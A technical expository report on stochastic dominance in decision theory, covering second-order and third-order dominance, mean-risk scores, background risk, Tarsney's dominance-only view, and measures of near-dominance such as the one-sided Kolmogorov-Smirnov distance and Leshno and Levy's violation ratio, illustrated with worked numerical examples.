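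Abe's simple procedure for finding them starts with the three smallest outcomes at which the current distribution has, in order, too little, too much and too little probability compared with the target. It moves probability from the middle outcome to the outer two, keeping the mean fixed, and repeats. Going from C to A takes two steps, the exchanges of 5 and 7 described above.

### Mean and spread

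If two options have equal means, the dominant one never has the larger variance. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) shows that the variance is twice the area between the curve I_X and the curve for a sure payment of the mean. The variances of A and C are 8 and 2, and the area between their shortfall curves is 3, half the difference between the variances.

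When two options have the same mean, the one with lower variance doesn't always have second-order dominance. Suppose one option pays 1, 6, 6, 6 or 6 with equal chances and another pays 3, 3, 3, 3 or 13. Both have a mean of 5, and their variances are 4 and 16. Someone with the utility function √x prefers the first, but someone with −1/x, who fears low outcomes more, prefers the second. Both functions are increasing and concave, so neither option has second-order dominance over the other.

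If X and Y are normally distributed, X dominates Y exactly when its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger. If the standard deviations differ, the two CDFs cross exactly once, and the option with the smaller standard deviation has the lower CDF to the left of the crossing. The area under its CDF is smaller there, and the gap between the two areas grows up to the crossing, then shrinks towards the difference between the means. The gap therefore never becomes negative if that option's mean is at least as high. An option with the larger standard deviation can't dominate, because it has the larger shortfall at very low targets.

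Second-order dominance therefore doesn't rank the training programmes from the previous section either, because the new one has both the higher mean and the higher standard deviation.

A similar argument shortens the check for any smooth distributions. The difference between two shortfall curves can turn from falling to rising only where the CDFs cross, so it is enough to compare the areas under the CDFs up to each crossing, and then the means. *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025) extends this reduction to higher orders of dominance.

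### Scores that agree with dominance

A mean-risk rule scores each option by its mean minus a weight λ times some measure of risk. These scores can rank any two options, but with the wrong measure of risk they can rank the dominated option higher, as happened with variance in the previous section. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that this cannot happen if the rule counts only deviations below the mean and λ is no greater than 1.

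Their simplest measure is the absolute semideviation, the expected shortfall below the option's own mean, which is I_X(m_X) if m_X is the mean of X. Suppose X dominates Y. Because the slope of I_X is a probability, and so at most 1, raising the target from m_Y to m_X adds at most m_X − m_Y to the shortfall. Therefore

I_X(m_X) ≤ I_X(m_Y) + (m_X − m_Y) ≤ I_Y(m_Y) + (m_X − m_Y)

The second inequality holds because X dominates Y. Combining the two inequalities and rearranging gives m_X − I_X(m_X) ≥ m_Y − I_Y(m_Y), so X scores at least as high as Y when λ = 1. The same is true for weights between 0 and 1, because X's mean is at least as high as Y's.

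The semideviations of A, B, C and D are 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 and 2.4. With λ = 1 the scores are 4.8, 3.8, 5.4 and 4.6, so C comes first. With λ = 0.5 they are 5.4, 4.4, 5.7 and 5.8, so D comes first. Dominance does not rank C and D against each other, and their order here depends on λ. No permitted λ puts A above C or B above any other option.

A weight λ above 1 can rank an option below one that it dominates. A free ticket with a 20% chance of paying 1 has a mean of 0.2 and a semideviation of 0.16. With λ = 1.5 it scores 0.2 − 1.5 × 0.16 = −0.04, which is worse than the score of 0 for having no ticket.

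Two options can also have the same score when one dominates the other. A coin toss that wins or loses 20 has a mean of 0 and a semideviation of 10. So does a gamble that wins 1,000 with probability 1%, loses 1,000 with probability 1%, and otherwise pays nothing. The coin toss dominates the gamble. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend breaking such ties by choosing the option with the smaller standard deviation.

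Their result also holds for the standard semideviation, the root-mean-square deviation below the mean. The ordinary standard deviation works with weights up to 1 only if the distributions are symmetric.

In practice the older mean-variance rule often does little harm. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a 1972 comparison by Porter and Gaumnitz of more than 900 randomly selected share portfolios, in which the rule and second-order dominance led to similar choices. The main difference was that the mean-variance rule kept some portfolios with low means and low variances that second-order dominance eliminated.

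### A single bad outcome can block the ranking

If X's worst possible outcome is lower than Y's, X can't dominate Y, because for any target between those two outcomes, X has some expected shortfall and Y has none. This is true however unlikely X's worst outcome is and however large its other outcomes are. D's worst outcome is 3 and C's is 4, so D would not dominate C even if D's best outcome were 16 million instead of 16.

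*Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) repeats an example that Leshno and Levy published in 2002. A lottery that pays a million dollars with probability 99% and nothing with probability 1% does not dominate a sure payment of one dollar, because someone could value each cent equally up to one dollar and care nothing for money beyond it. This person gets an expected utility of 0.99 from the lottery and 1 from the sure dollar. The lottery still wouldn't dominate if the chance of getting nothing were one in a billion.

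Hardly anyone has such preferences, and relaxed forms of dominance exclude them. But under the strict definition, comparing two designs on a thousand simulated winters each starts with the single worst winter for each design. Those two results depend heavily on which random values the program drew, so analysts use formal tests to allow for sampling error.

### The choice of scale

Measuring outcomes on a different increasing scale never changes a first-order ranking, but it can change a second-order one. Squaring the outcomes gives A a higher mean than C, so C no longer dominates A.

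Taking logarithms has the opposite effect on C and D, which are unranked on the original scale but ranked on the log scale. The running sums of the logarithms are 1.39, 3.00, 4.79, 6.73 and 8.81 for C, and 1.10, 2.20, 3.30, 5.60 and 8.37 for D, so C dominates D. The comparison now covers only people whose utility is an increasing concave function of log x, who are at least as averse to risk as someone with logarithmic utility. Someone with square-root utility is less averse to risk and still prefers D, which gives an average utility of 2.47, compared with 2.43 for C.

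An increasing concave change of scale, such as taking logarithms, preserves every second-order ranking and may add new ones. No other increasing change of scale preserves the ranking of every pair. This follows from Rothschild and Stiglitz's result that a function is concave if and only if its average is never higher for the riskier of two options with equal means. An analyst who reports second-order dominance should therefore say whether the outcomes were tonnes, profits or logarithms, and why it is reasonable to assume risk aversion on that scale.

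### When the numbers are costs

For costs, people who dislike risk worry about high numbers, so the comparison has to use the upper tail. The formula follows from treating a cost K as a gain of −K. The shortfall of −K below a target of −c is max(K − c, 0), the amount by which the cost exceeds a budget of c. Everyone who prefers lower costs and dislikes risk therefore favours X over Y exactly when

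E[max(X − c, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − c, 0)] for every budget c.

This expected overrun equals the area to the right of c between the CDF and the horizontal line at height 1. For samples of equal size, sort the costs from highest to lowest. The better option is the one whose running total is never larger. If the four options were repair bills, the totals would be:

| Option | Highest | Highest 2 | Highest 3 | Highest 4 | All 5 |
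|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| C | 8 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 30 |
| D | 16 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 |

B and C are both better than A and D, but neither is better than the other. B is cheaper on average, while C's largest bill is smaller.

The lower-tail formula gives wrong answers for these bills. It ranks C above B, although B costs less on average, and D above B, although D has the larger running total in every column of the table.

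When outcomes are costs, an analyst can choose the dominated option at first order, but this doesn't work at second order. The bills for A and C have the same average, but A's range from 2 to 10 and C's only from 4 to 8, so a risk-averse payer prefers C. The lower-tail formula already ranks C above A, so an analyst who reversed the ranking would wrongly choose A.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński explain these results with the identity that the expected overrun above c equals the expected shortfall below c, plus the mean, minus c. Comparing two options by expected overrun therefore gives the same result as comparing them by expected shortfall when their means are equal, as with A and C, but can give a different result when their means differ.

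Published definitions need the same care. Lakshmanan and colleagues use the excess above t in their general definition and, on a neighbouring page, the shortfall below t in their definition by order. The simplest safeguard is to negate every cost and apply the lower-tail formula to the results.

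## When the distribution curves cross and no ranking exists

If the CDFs of two options cross, two people who both prefer more to less can rank the options differently without either making a mistake. C's curve is lower than D's for outcomes from 3 to 6, and D's is lower from 7 to 16. C therefore gives the better chance of getting at least 5, and D the better chance of getting at least 8. The table gives four people's certainty equivalents for C and D, the sure amounts each person considers equally good.

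| Utility function | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 5.65 | 4.30 | C |
| ln x | 5.83 | 5.33 | C |
| √x | 5.91 | 6.11 | D |
| x | 6 | 7 | D |

All four prefer more to less, and none likes to gamble. The first two worry most about D's 60% chance of yielding only 3.

### Unranked options are not tied

C and D are not equally good. If they were, any small improvement to C would make it the better one, but adding 0.1 to each of C's outcomes leaves the two people in disagreement. The person with the square-root function then values C at 6.02, still less than 6.11 for D, and the person with the logarithm already preferred C. An analyst who reports a tie and chooses by some minor detail could give the person with the logarithm an option worth about 8% less to them than C.

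Options can also be unranked because people cannot rank the outcomes themselves. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, consider someone who has no preference between being a lawyer and being a poet, even if one of them pays a dollar more. One gamble makes this person a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. Another makes them a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar either way. Whichever way the coin lands, the person doesn't prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's. Dominance still favours the second gamble, because it gives the same chance of each career with more money. Francis and Gustafsson defend this ranking by arguing that the fulfilment of being a poet counts equally for both gambles, while the money favours the second. When outcomes lie on a single numerical scale, as in this report, only crossing curves leave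 options unranked.

### How common crossings are

Five of the six pairs among A, B, C and D cross. Two normal distributions with different standard deviations always do. If X has mean m_X and standard deviation σ_X, its CDF at x depends only on (x − m_X)/σ_X, the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The curves of X and Y meet where these distances are equal, at

x = (m_X σ_Y − m_Y σ_X) / (σ_Y − σ_X)

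The distribution curves for the two training programmes discussed earlier, with means of 0 and 0.337 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, cross at −0.674, the level below which the weakest quarter of the athletes perform.

A crossing can also be too remote to matter. Suppose two options have normally distributed outcomes, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.1, the other with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. Their curves cross at −8,990, and the chance that either option yields less than that is below one in 10^100,000. The first option still does not dominate the second. The violation ratio, the share of the area between two curves that lies on the wrong side, distinguishes such cases from serious crossings. Curves built from samples may also cross by chance, and a statistical test has to allow for this.

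### The undominated set

With several options, an analyst can remove each one that another dominates, leaving the undominated set. At first order, A dominates B, so the set contains A, C and D. At second order, C also dominates A, leaving C and D. Because dominance is transitive, every option removed from a finite list is dominated by one still in the set, so nobody in the relevant class needs to look outside it.

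An option remains in the set if no single rival is better for everyone, but this does not mean the option is recommended. A remains under first-order dominance because it suits some people, such as someone who needs 6 to pay one bill and another 2 to pay a second, equally important one. That person can pay 1 bill on average with A, but only 0.8 with C or D.

An option can also be undominated in every pairwise comparison and still be nobody's best choice. Suppose a fifth option, E, pays 3, 3, 5, 7 or 10 with equal chances. None of the other four dominates it, since A and B have lower worst outcomes, C has a lower best outcome, and D has a lower third-lowest outcome. But tossing a coin to choose between C and D is at least as likely as E to reach any given level, so the average of the expected utilities of C and D is at least as high as the expected utility of E. Anyone who maximises expected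 utility and always strictly prefers more must therefore rank C or D above E.

### Adding assumptions about preferences

Analysts can shrink the undominated set by assuming more about people's preferences. Second-order dominance assumes risk aversion. Third-order dominance also assumes that the utility gained from each extra unit falls more and more slowly as outcomes rise. The same fair gamble then reduces a person's expected utility less when they start from a higher outcome. The utility functions √x, ln x and −1/x all have this property.

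The third-order check compares expected squared shortfalls instead of expected shortfalls. X dominates Y if E[max(x − X, 0)²] is no larger than E[max(x − Y, 0)²] at every target x. For example, let X pay 4 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4, and let Y pay 2 with probability 1/4 and 6 with probability 3/4. Both have a mean of 5 and a variance of 3, but X's less likely payoff is above the mean and Y's is below it. X has the smaller expected shortfall at a target of 4 (0 against 0.5), and Y has the smaller one at a target of 6 (1 against 1.5), so second-order dominance does not rank them. The expected squared shortfalls are 0 for X and 1 for Y at a target of 4, 3 and 4 at a target of 6, and equal from 8 upwards. X's expected squared shortfall is never larger than Y's, so X dominates at third order.

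Higher orders add assumptions of the same kind, but no order ranks C and D. C can't dominate because its mean is lower, and every order includes people with straight-line utility functions, who consider only the mean. D can't dominate because its worst outcome is lower, and every order includes people who care only about shortfalls below 4.

Asking a decision maker a few questions can work better. Suppose someone who dislikes risk also prefers a sure 7 to a coin toss between 3 and 16. This means that 2u(7) ≥ u(3) + u(16), which limits how much the outcome of 16 can add to D's appeal. C has the higher total utility if

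u(4) + u(5) + u(6) + u(7) + u(8) ≥ 3u(3) + u(10) + u(16)

If we replace u(16) with the larger amount 2u(7) − u(3) and cancel one u(7), we get a stricter condition, u(4) + u(5) + u(6) + u(8) ≥ 2u(3) + u(7) + u(10). The running sums are 4, 9, 15 and 23 on the left and 3, 6, 13 and 23 on the right, so the condition holds for every risk-averse person. One answer is therefore enough to rank C above D. The opposite answer would not have settled the ranking, because some risk-averse people who prefer the coin toss also prefer C to D.

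In a 2015 paper on decisions with incomplete preference information, Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage generalised this approach. They keep every utility function consistent with the decision maker's answers and with general traits such as risk aversion. One of their methods is to find each option's lowest expected utility across these functions and choose the option for which it is highest.

### Choosing by another rule

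A decision maker can also apply a separate rule to choose from the undominated set. Choosing the highest mean gives D, and choosing the best worst outcome gives C. C is more likely to reach a target of 5, with a probability of 80% against 40% for D, but D is more likely to reach a target of 8, with 40% against 20% for C. Because the choice depends on the rule, an analyst should state the rule and explain why it suits the decision.

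Removing the dominated options first is still useful because it limits the harm from a flawed ranking rule. Otherwise, for example, a variance penalty could rank an option that always pays more below one that always pays less.

### Background risk can create a ranking

Someone choosing between investments X and Y usually faces other risks too, such as uncertainty about their job, health and house price. If Z is the combined outcome of these other risks, the choice is between X + Z and Y + Z. When the distribution curves of X and Y cross, adding the same independent Z to both can produce curves that don't cross.

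Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that if X and Y have finite means and X has the higher one, then X + Z first-order dominates Y + Z for some independent risk Z. Conversely, if Z has a finite mean and X and Y have different distributions, X + Z can first-order dominate Y + Z only if X has the higher mean. They also proved that if X and Y have equal means and X has the lower variance, then X + Z second-order dominates Y + Z for some independent Z.

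The reason lies in how Z changes the gap between the curves. If Z has density f, then

F_{Y+Z}(x) − F_{X+Z}(x) = ∫ [F_Y(t) − F_X(t)] f(x − t) dt

The new gap at x is a weighted combination of all the old gaps. The total area under the old gaps equals the difference between the means, which is positive. If f is nearly flat over the range where the two curves differ, all the old gaps get nearly equal weight, so the new gap is positive too. The hard part of the proof is finding a distribution that is flat enough everywhere, including in its tails.

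Adding more independent noise never undoes the ranking. The sum of the noise needed for each pair is therefore a single Z that works for a list of options with different means. With Z added, everyone who prefers more to less would rank the options by their means.

### A gamble worked through

Suppose someone can accept or refuse a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. Neither choice dominates if we consider the gamble alone, because refusing avoids the possible loss and accepting gives a chance of the gain. Now suppose this person's wealth W follows a Laplace distribution centred at 0 with scale s. Its density, e^(−|w|/s)/(2s), falls by the same proportion with each unit of distance from the centre.

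Far below the centre, the probability that W is at most x is ½e^(x/s). Winning 11 means that W had to be at most x − 11 for the total to be at most x, and losing 10 means that W had to be at most x + 10. For x below −10, accepting the gamble therefore multiplies the chance of ending at or below x by

½(e^(−11/s) + e^(10/s))

Accepting can dominate only if this factor is at most 1, which requires s to be about 110 or more. Accepting makes every very bad result slightly more likely at s = 100, where the factor is 1.0005, and slightly less likely at s = 120, where it is 0.9997.

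The same condition is enough at all other levels. Accepting helps the person clear a level x if their wealth was within 11 below it and they win, and hurts if their wealth was within 10 above it and they lose. If g(x) is the density of wealth at x, then the density is at least g(x) × e^(−d/s) at a distance d below x and at most g(x) × e^(d/s) at a distance d above it. The chance of being in the helpful range is therefore at least g(x) × s × (1 − e^(−11/s)), and the chance of being in the harmful range is at most g(x) × s × (e^(10/s) − 1). The first bound is at least as large as the second exactly when the factor above is at most 1.

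The approach also ranks C and D. D has the higher mean, and adding independent Laplace risk with a scale of 11 or more to both makes D dominate C. The person with the function −1/x preferred C by a wide margin, but was judging the options without any other risk.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) generalised the calculation in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They measure the riskiness of a gamble X by the number R that solves E[e^(−X/R)] = 1, which is about 110 for this gamble. For small gambles, R is roughly the mean of X² divided by twice the mean of X. They measure background risk by S, the reciprocal of the fastest rate at which its density rises, relative to its height, as wealth increases. For a Laplace distribution, S equals s. Accepting dominates whenever the gamble has a positive mean and R is at most S, but not if R exceeds S.

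They computed how large the standard deviation of wealth, in dollars, has to be for their result to guarantee dominance:

| Win or lose, equal chances | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 10 | 156 | 200 | 3,318 |
| 110 or 100 | 1,557 | 1,997 | 10,498 |
| 550 or 500 | 7,784 | 9,983 | 23,525 |

The logistic distribution is bell-shaped but has thicker tails than the normal. Normal risk without a floor is never enough for dominance. Its density shrinks by a larger proportion with each step to the left, so at some very low level of wealth, losing 10 raises the chance of ending up below that level by more than winning 11 lowers it. The last column assumes a mean wealth of $100,000 and that the person's wealth can't fall below zero, for example because of bankruptcy protection, so only levels above zero matter.

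The annual return on $100,000 in a fund that tracks the American stock market has a standard deviation of about $15,000. Yet in a survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of an American bank's clients, who had a median wealth above $10 million, turned down a hypothetical gamble to win $550 or lose $500. Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can combine aversion to such small gambles, respect for first-order dominance and attention to background risk. People who refuse such gambles must either violate dominance or consider them separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing.

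The theorem is consistent with exponential utility, −e^(−αx), even though someone with this function makes the same choice at any level of wealth and so should ignore independent background risk. If the background has tails thick enough for the theorem to apply to a gamble this person would refuse, their expected utility is minus infinity whether they accept or refuse, so the comparison is undefined.

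### Tarsney's proposal

Most theorists treat dominance as a minimum requirement that leaves many choices open. Tarsney proposes that it is the only requirement, so an option is rational exactly when no alternative dominates it. He calls this view radically revisionary and knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski, who defended it in 2011 on different grounds. By itself the view seems too permissive, because it would let someone choose a slightly better chance of saving 10 lives over a chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney argues that background uncertainty removes most of this freedom.

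Tarsney's main example concerns people who care, at least in part, about the total amount of value in the world. They don't know how much value the rest of the universe contains, and this uncertainty is enormous compared with the effects of any ordinary choice. Tarsney requires the distribution of this background value to have exponential or heavier tails, meaning that the proportional rate at which its density changes never exceeds some finite limit. An option with the higher mean then dominates its rival once the background distribution is spread widely enough.

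An option that causes one death with probability 50% and saves two lives with probability p has a positive expected effect if p is above 25%. Tarsney adds background uncertainty with a Laplace distribution that has 95% of its probability within 500 lives of the centre. The option then dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%, so dominance requires almost the same choices as maximising the expected number of lives saved.

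When an option offers a tiny chance of a huge payoff, dominance can require a much higher probability than a positive expected effect does. If the possible gain is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected effect is positive once p exceeds 0.025%, but the option dominates only once p exceeds about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

With a Laplace background of scale s, a sure gain of 1 reduces the chance of ending below any level under the centre by a fraction 1 − e^(−1/s), which is about 1/s. A chance p of an astronomically large gain reduces it by a fraction p at most, however large the gain, so it can't dominate the sure gain if p is less than about 1/s. Tarsney suggests that uncertainty about the value in the universe spans at least a billion lives, so this limit on p would probably be no more than about one in a billion.

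Tarsney applies this to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that the future could hold 10^52 lives, so reducing the risk of human extinction by 10^−30 has an expected value of 10^22 lives. Maximising expected value would require people to choose this reduction over saving a billion lives today. On Tarsney's view they may choose either. If the chance of success were well above one in a billion, however, dominance could require them to choose the reduction in extinction risk. Tarsney accepts this because he argues that the case for dominance is far stronger than our intuitions about small probabilities. He would therefore treat such a result as a discovery rather than a reason to reject the principle.

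### Objections to the argument from background risk

The argument assumes that the background uncertainty is independent of the options, which is often false. A drought that ruins a farmer's crop may also lower the value of the farm, and doubts about which animals have feelings affect both the value of helping them and the value already in the world. Tarsney makes independence part of the definition, so only uncertainty unrelated to the choice and its results counts as background. The argument can still work when some uncertainty is correlated with the options, because that part can be treated as part of each option's outcome. But this generally spreads the outcomes more widely, so more independent risk is then needed to rank the options.

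Another objection is that real risks may not have thick enough tails. If the background has a worst possible value, accepting a gamble that might lose lowers the worst possible total, so accepting can't dominate declining. Mu and colleagues reply that only someone extremely risk-averse would refuse a very favourable small gamble for this reason, and that a floor on wealth removes the problem.

Tarsney gives three arguments for thick tails in the moral case. First, thinner tails would require a person to be more and more confident about which of two neighbouring values is more likely as both values get further from anything the person's evidence bears on. Second, the number of beings whose welfare counts depends partly on the size of the universe, and cosmologists have proposed a distribution for that size with tails much heavier than exponential. Third, someone unsure which distribution is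 right should average the candidates, and the average will have thick tails if any candidate with nonzero probability does.

Very heavy tails can leave expected value undefined. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined mean. Dominance can still rank options when this happens. When Tarsney replaced the Laplace background with a Cauchy distribution, whose mean is undefined, the threshold for the option that saves two lives rose only from about 25.2% to 26.0%.

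The most basic objection is that uncertainty about distant galaxies should not affect whether to accept a gamble here. Tarsney grants that this dependence seems implausible at first, but his general defence of dominance suggests a reply. A person might refuse the 11-or-10 gamble because refusing guarantees that they won't lose. But when their wealth is already uncertain, refusing doesn't guarantee any level of final wealth, and if accepting dominates, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level.

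If distant uncertainty is irrelevant, then adding an independent background never changes which option is better. By the theorem of Pomatto and colleagues, anyone who accepts this and respects dominance must rank options by their means even without any background, and so must pursue tiny chances of huge payoffs. Kosonen presents a version of this argument in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, and also argues that dominance is inconsistent with the separability principle, which treats unaffected parts of the world as irrelevant. Tarsney keeps dominance and rejects separability.

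The University of Toronto staff page *Christian Tarsney* lists a forthcoming article in *Noûs*, *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*, which appears to be the published form of the proposal. The page also lists *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, published in 2025. According to *Summary*, an online digest of that article, Tarsney argues against the view that people must refuse tiny chances of huge payoffs, and favours leaving some preferences incomplete, so that people may either pursue or refuse such chances.

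## Measuring how far two options are from dominance

A single bad outcome can block dominance, so analysts also measure how badly dominance fails, either by the amount of probability involved or by the area between the cumulative distribution curves.

### The largest gap between two curves

The two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between two options is the largest vertical gap between their CDFs, whichever curve is higher. The one-sided KS distance of X over Y is the largest amount by which F_X exceeds F_Y, and it is zero exactly when X dominates Y at first order. Each pair of options has two one-sided distances, one in each direction, and the two-sided distance is the larger of them.

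A's curve is 0.2 above C's for outcomes from 2 up to 5, and C's is 0.2 above A's from 7 up to 10, so the distance is 0.2 in each direction. For C and D, the distance is 0.6 in one direction and 0.4 in the other. At an outcome of 3, D's curve is at 0.6 and C's is at 0. Between 8 and 10, C's curve is at 1 and D's is at 0.6.

The table gives the one-sided distance of each row's option over each column's option.

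| | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |

The two-sided distance is 0.2 both between A and B and between A and C, but A dominates B, whereas the curves of A and C cross. So the two-sided distance alone can't show whether the curves cross or, if they don't, which option is better. The two one-sided distances can, because one of them is zero under dominance and both are positive when the curves cross.

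An analyst should report the one-sided distances in both directions, because one small distance is not enough by itself. The distance of B over A is only 0.2, although A dominates B. Two options with almost identical distributions have small distances in both directions.

### What the one-sided distance means

For two samples of equal size, we can find the one-sided distance by removing outcomes until one sample dominates the other. To make C dominate D, we remove C's lowest outcomes and equally many of D's highest. Removing one of each leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 for C and 3, 3, 3 and 10 for D, so C does not yet dominate because its highest outcome, 8, is below D's 10. Removing two of each leaves 6, 7 and 8 for C and 3, 3 and 3 for D, so C now dominates. The distance of C over D is therefore two outcomes out of five, or 0.4.

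del Barrio and colleagues prove the general result. The one-sided distance of X over Y is the smallest share of both populations that we must set aside for the rest of X to dominate the rest of Y. It is also the smallest possible probability that X ends below Y, over all joint constructions, the random procedures that produce both outcomes together.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues apply the first reading to the heights of 12-year-olds in an American health survey. The girls dominate once the shortest 4.6% of the girls and the tallest 4.6% of the boys are set aside. For the boys to dominate, the shortest 12.3% of the boys and the tallest 12.3% of the girls must be set aside.

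The proof first shows that no joint construction can beat the one-sided distance. Whenever X is at most x, either Y is also at most x or Y is higher than X. So for every x,

F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) + P(X < Y)

The probability that X ends below Y is at least the largest value of F_X(x) − F_Y(x) over all x.

The following construction reaches this bound. Let d be the distance, and draw a random number p uniformly between 0 and 1. Let Y be Q_Y(p), and let X be Q_X(p + d) if p + d is less than 1 and Q_X(p + d − 1) otherwise. Shifting a uniform random number by d and wrapping it around at 1 gives another uniform random number, so X keeps its correct distribution. When p + d is less than 1, F_X is at least p + d at the outcome Q_X(p + d). F_X is never more than d above F_Y, so F_Y is at least p at that outcome, and Q_Y(p) is therefore no higher than Q_X(p + d). X can then be below Y only when p is at least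 1 − d, which has probability d.

For C over D, this construction pairs D's three outcomes of 3 with C's 6, 7 and 8, and D's 10 and 16 with C's 4 and 5. We set aside the last two pairs. In general, no smaller share is enough, because if setting aside a share s left X dominant, we could pair the remaining outcomes so that X was never lower than Y, and X would then be below Y with probability at most s.

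The result is useful when two options share simulation runs, because shared runs are one possible joint construction. The fraction of runs in which the first option does worse than the second is therefore at least the one-sided distance of the first over the second.

The distance also limits how much anyone can lose by choosing one option over the other. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) notes that the smallest probability that X ends below Y equals the largest expected-utility advantage that Y can have over X for any increasing utility function running from 0 to 1. The loss from choosing C over D is largest for someone who cares only about getting 9, which D yields with probability 0.4 and C never yields.

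### Other ways of pairing the outcomes

Pairing outcomes of the same rank gives another measure of disagreement, the share of quantiles out of order, which is the fraction of p for which Q_X(p) is below Q_Y(p). Galton used this measure on Darwin's samples. A is below C at the two lowest ranks, so the share is 0.4, twice the one-sided distance of 0.2.

Another measure is the probability that X ends below Y when the two outcomes are drawn independently. For A and C, this happens in 11 of the 25 combinations, so the probability is 0.44. Both measures are probabilities that X ends below Y under some joint distribution, so neither can be smaller than the one-sided distance. The independent measure is also a poor indicator of dominance, since an outcome of A is below one of B with probability 0.4 even though A dominates B.

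del Barrio and colleagues compare the three measures on normal distributions. Y has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and X has a standard deviation of 20 and a mean of either 116 or 105.

| | Mean of X is 116 | Mean of X is 105 |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided KS distance of X over Y | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| Share of quantiles out of order | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Probability that X is below Y, independent draws | 0.24 | 0.41 |

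In the first case, F_X exceeds F_Y by the most at about 77.4, where X has a 2.7% chance of yielding that amount or less and Y has a 1.2% chance. A generator that uses the quantile functions produces a lower outcome for X than for Y about 5% of the time. A generator designed for this pair can reduce this to 1.5% but no further.

The share of quantiles out of order has a natural meaning when rank belongs to a person. If talent fixes each athlete's rank, a share of 0.05 means that 95% of athletes do at least as well under the new training programme. For normal distributions with different standard deviations, Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the formula

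share out of order = 1 − Φ((m_X − m_Y) / |σ_X − σ_Y|)

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Only the ratio of the two differences matters, which makes the share unreliable for very similar distributions. Means of 100.16 and 100 with standard deviations of 10.1 and 10 also give a share of about 0.05, although the one-sided distance is only about 0.0002. If the standard deviations are equal, the share jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as X's mean drops below Y's, however slightly.

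### Probability without amounts

The KS distance doesn't measure how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one supplier charges exactly 10.00 and another exactly 10.01. Between the two prices, one CDF is 1 and the other is 0, so the KS distance is 1, its maximum. It would also be 1 if the second supplier charged a million.

The opposite error, a small distance despite a large possible loss, is more dangerous. Suppose one option pays 10 with probability 99% and something less with probability 1%, and the alternative is a sure 9. The one-sided distance of the first option over the second is 0.01 whether the bad outcome is 8.99 or a loss of a million.

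This drawback arises because the distance, like first-order dominance itself, stays the same under any strictly increasing change of scale. Del Barrio and colleagues consider this property highly desirable in a measure of departure from dominance.

### The violation ratio

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed a condition that takes account of amounts. It uses what later writers call the violation ratio of X over Y, which is the area between the two curves where F_X lies above F_Y, divided by the total area between them. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. Unless the distributions are identical, the ratio of X over Y and the ratio of Y over X add to 1.

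D's curve is above C's by 0.6 between 3 and 4, by 0.4 between 4 and 5, and by 0.2 between 5 and 6, for a total area of 1.2. C's curve is above D's from 7 to 16, with an area of 2.2 between them. The violation ratio of D over C is therefore 1.2/3.4, or about 0.35. When the samples are the same size, the ratio can also be computed directly from the sorted values. D's values are lower than C's by 1, 2 and 3 at the three lowest ranks and higher by 3 and 8 at the other two, so the ratio is (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 8) = 6/17, again about 0.35.

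C is closer to dominating D by KS distance (0.4, against 0.6 for D dominating C), which measures the gap in probability. D is closer to dominating C by area (0.35 against 0.65), because D's advantage at the top of the distribution is large.

The contrast is greatest when a small chance of a slightly worse outcome comes with a large chance of an enormous gain. Suppose X pays 2 with probability 1% and a million otherwise, and Y pays a sure 3. X does not dominate Y, and the one-sided distance is 0.01. The area on the wrong side is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the area on the right side is 0.99 × 999,997, or about 990,000. The violation ratio is about 1 in 100 million.

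*Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2025) applies the same calculation to Lorenz curves, which show the share of total income that the poorest part of a population receives. When the ratio is smaller, more Gini-type measures agree on which population is more equal.

### The people who agree

Leshno and Levy link the ratio to a class of people. X almost dominates Y at level ε, for some ε between 0 and ½, if the violation ratio of X over Y is at most ε. This holds exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for everyone whose marginal utility satisfies

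u′(x) ≤ (1/ε − 1) × (lowest value of u′)

at every x in the range of outcomes. Marginal utility, u′, is the value a person puts on a small extra unit. The condition limits how much more one unit can be worth than another.

To see why, let m be the lowest and M the highest marginal utility of some person. Choosing X instead of Y gains this person at least m for each unit of area on the right side and costs at most M for each unit on the wrong side:

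E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] ≥ m × (right area) − M × (wrong area)

The difference in expected utility can't be negative if M/m is at most the right area divided by the wrong area, which is 1/ε − 1 when the violation ratio equals ε. A person whose marginal utility is M where F_X is above F_Y, and m elsewhere, is indifferent between X and Y when M/m equals this bound and prefers Y when M/m is larger.

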